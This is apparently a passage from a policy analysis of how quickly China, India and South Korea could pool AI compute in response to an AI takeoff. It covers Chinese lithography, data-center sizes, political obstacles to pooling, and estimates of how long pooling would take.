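Progress has still been slow. The team finished a prototype in early 2025 that could produce the right light but hadn't made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. As of August 2026, the prototype still hadn't produced any chips (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). A Chinese startup recently unveiled a new light source and promised to commercialize it in three to five years, but experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with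 ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable machine within a decade.

Even China's older type of lithography machine is scarce. James put production at five a year, compared with 130 at ASML. The best Chinese machine uses lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). The project's main obstacle now is precision optics, which Beijing can't obtain by giving orders. If superintelligence arrives around 2030, the new machines will probably have contributed little compute.

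### How large the biggest sites are

A Chinese project would have to use many sites, because China's data centers are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI found in November that this is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. A pool of 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or two-thirds of the chips in China, would fill about 15 sites the size of Horinger.

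Horinger is about two years behind the largest American data centers in size. According to Epoch AI, the largest single site in August 2024 was a Google data center in Papillion, Nebraska, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger reached that size in August 2026.

Construction at Horinger wasn't unusually fast either. Workers started clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building began operating 20 months later with 19,000 H100-equivalents. Two more buildings brought the total to 81,000 over the following 14 months. Epoch AI expects 141,000 by early 2028. If the compute at the world's largest site keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger will fall from 7% of that amount to about 2% by then.

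Other Chinese clusters sound larger because their owners report size in chips rather than H100-equivalents. The state-backed company Sugon announced in July 2026 that it had completed a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger's next building imply that one of Huawei's newest chips has about half the computing power of an H100. If Sugon's chips are no faster than Huawei's, its cluster has at most about 50,000 H100-equivalents.

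China is working on fast links that could make up for the small size of its sites. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a 40-city network that started operating in December 2025 and is claimed to be 98% as efficient as a single data center. That figure may not hold for every workload, because efficiency depends heavily on what the chips are doing.

### Whether China has a national AI project

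As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that China has a single national AI project. The leading developers are still separate companies that raise their own money. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that in October DeepSeek was seeking at least $12 billion from investors, with backing from Tencent. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, published in May, concludes that the central government hasn't settled on one approach to AI and is supporting several.

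A secret project is possible, since the lithography effort ran for years before reporters described it. But a pool of compute is harder to hide than a laboratory. Pooling would take chips from companies whose customers would notice, and satellites can photograph large data centers and their cooling equipment. A small secret team of researchers is more plausible than a secret project with most of the country's chips.

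In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government begins pooling compute in mid-2026 and nearly finishes the following year. That now looks too early, but AI has also advanced more slowly than in the scenario. At 65–75% of the scenario's pace, the events it set in mid-2026 would happen between about December 2026 and March 2027. If Chinese leaders are waiting for more capable AI before they pool compute, the lack of a project so far is only weak evidence against the forecast, though the lack of one by the end of 2027 would be much stronger evidence.

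### Why Beijing might hold back

Chinese AI companies compete at least as fiercely as American ones. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin 2026) describes price wars that have wiped out profits across the industry. ByteDance cut the price of one model by 99% in 2024, and its large competitors followed within days. Companies also poach one another's researchers, sometimes offering millions of dollars. After years of this rivalry, their employees may not work well together if the government orders the companies to merge.

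Provincial governments have their own reasons to resist pooling. More than 30 of them support AI companies, and local officials advance their careers by producing visible successes in industries that Beijing favors. Many cities offer vouchers that typically pay 30–60% of a company's computing costs, and Hangzhou has offered vouchers worth up to $1.1 million. These subsidies attract companies to local data centers, which helps spread compute across the country. If a national project took the chips from a city's data center, the mayor would also lose the companies that use it.

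The most important reason may be that Chinese policymakers aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence, as Chan told Congress. American Affairs describes a common Chinese view that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that most of the benefits go to whoever finds good uses for it. The government's AI Plus plan aims to integrate AI deeply into six areas of the economy and society, reaching 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Seizing the chips that hospitals and factories rely on would set that plan back.

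Some people in China disagree. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu, two leading startups, have said they are trying to build artificial general intelligence by scaling up language models. American Affairs also reports signs that party officials are taking superintelligence seriously. If those officials came to believe the US was about to build it, the benefits of spreading chips around the economy would seem much less important to them.

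### What Beijing could do in a crisis

Beijing could probably issue an order and get companies to obey it within weeks. Lin doubts that the state directs Chinese AI but agrees that it has the legal power to compel companies. A Chinese company would also have little hope of getting a court to suspend the order, so Beijing would avoid one of the longest delays in the American case.

China's treatment of the payments company Ant Group gives some idea of how quickly it could pool compute. In November 2020, regulators stopped Ant's enormous share sale almost overnight, two days before trading was due to begin. They then told the company to restructure, a process that took more than two and a half years and ended when they announced a final fine in July 2023. Regulators weren't facing an emergency, so a takeover of AI companies could go faster. But pooling compute is more like the restructuring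 than like stopping the share sale, because the government needs the companies' engineers to keep working.

China would also have to notice that a takeoff had begun in the United States, perhaps before American companies released the models involved. Chinese intelligence agencies might find out in time, but leaders would still have to believe them. A lagging state that can pool compute faster can lose part of that advantage by starting later.

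A reasonable guess is that China would need one to three months to notice the takeoff, decide on a response and get companies to comply, compared with five weeks to ten months in the US. The technical work would take at least as long as in the US, because China's chips are more varied and its sites smaller. Getting copies of a model running at the main hubs might take another one to three months. That gives a total of two to six months for a basic pool, and considerably longer for one that could train a frontier model.

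With the figures from the earlier example, a three-month process would break even if the takeoff lasted just under five months, though China could still be falling further behind the US.

### India and South Korea

Two democracies have created public pools of AI chips in about a year, faster than China has built its national network. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a target of at least 10,000 chips. In January 2025 the government selected companies to supply 18,693 chips, and in March it opened a website where startups and researchers could apply to use them. By the end of 2025 the pool had grown to about 38,000 chips.

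South Korea announced in February 2025 that it would acquire 10,000 advanced chips by the end of the year. The legislature approved the money in May. In July the government chose three cloud companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, to buy and run about 13,000 chips. Companies and universities were due to start using them in February 2026.

| | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the program or its funding | March 2024 | May 2025 |
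| Choice of suppliers | January 2025 | July 2025 |
| Start of general access | March 2025 | February 2026 (planned) |
| Time from approval to access | 12 months | 9 months |
| Chips | About 38,000 by the end of 2025 | About 13,000 |

Both governments saved time by using private cloud companies' data centers. South Korea's plan for a new national computing center went much more slowly. Two rounds of bidding in 2025 attracted no offers, partly because companies disliked terms that gave the public sector a 51% stake. After the government relaxed the terms, a group led by Samsung SDS made an offer, but the center isn't due to have its first 15,000 chips until 2028.

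For both pools, the governments rented or bought extra capacity from willing suppliers and divided it among many users, so neither is consolidation in the strict sense. South Korea has come closer with a contest to build national AI models. It chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to eliminate some at each stage, which would leave more chips for the winners.

These pools are far too small to compete at the frontier. Even if every chip in India's pool were as fast as an H100, the pool would have about 2% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. South Korea's chips are newer, but they add up to fewer than 30,000 H100-equivalents.

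South Korea could have a more serious project if it also pooled private chips. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply over 260,000 chips to the country, mostly to companies such as Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. These would equal around 600,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as SpaceX's AI developer used at the end of 2025. By the time all the chips arrive, the leading American projects will probably be several times larger than they were at the end of 2025.

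A small pool can still run a model someone else trained. South Korea's 13,000 chips have enough memory for roughly 500 copies of the two-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. A government with that many chips could use a strong open-weight model for its own research soon after the model is released. But it would depend on other countries for each new model, and a developer could withhold its best models by keeping their weights private.
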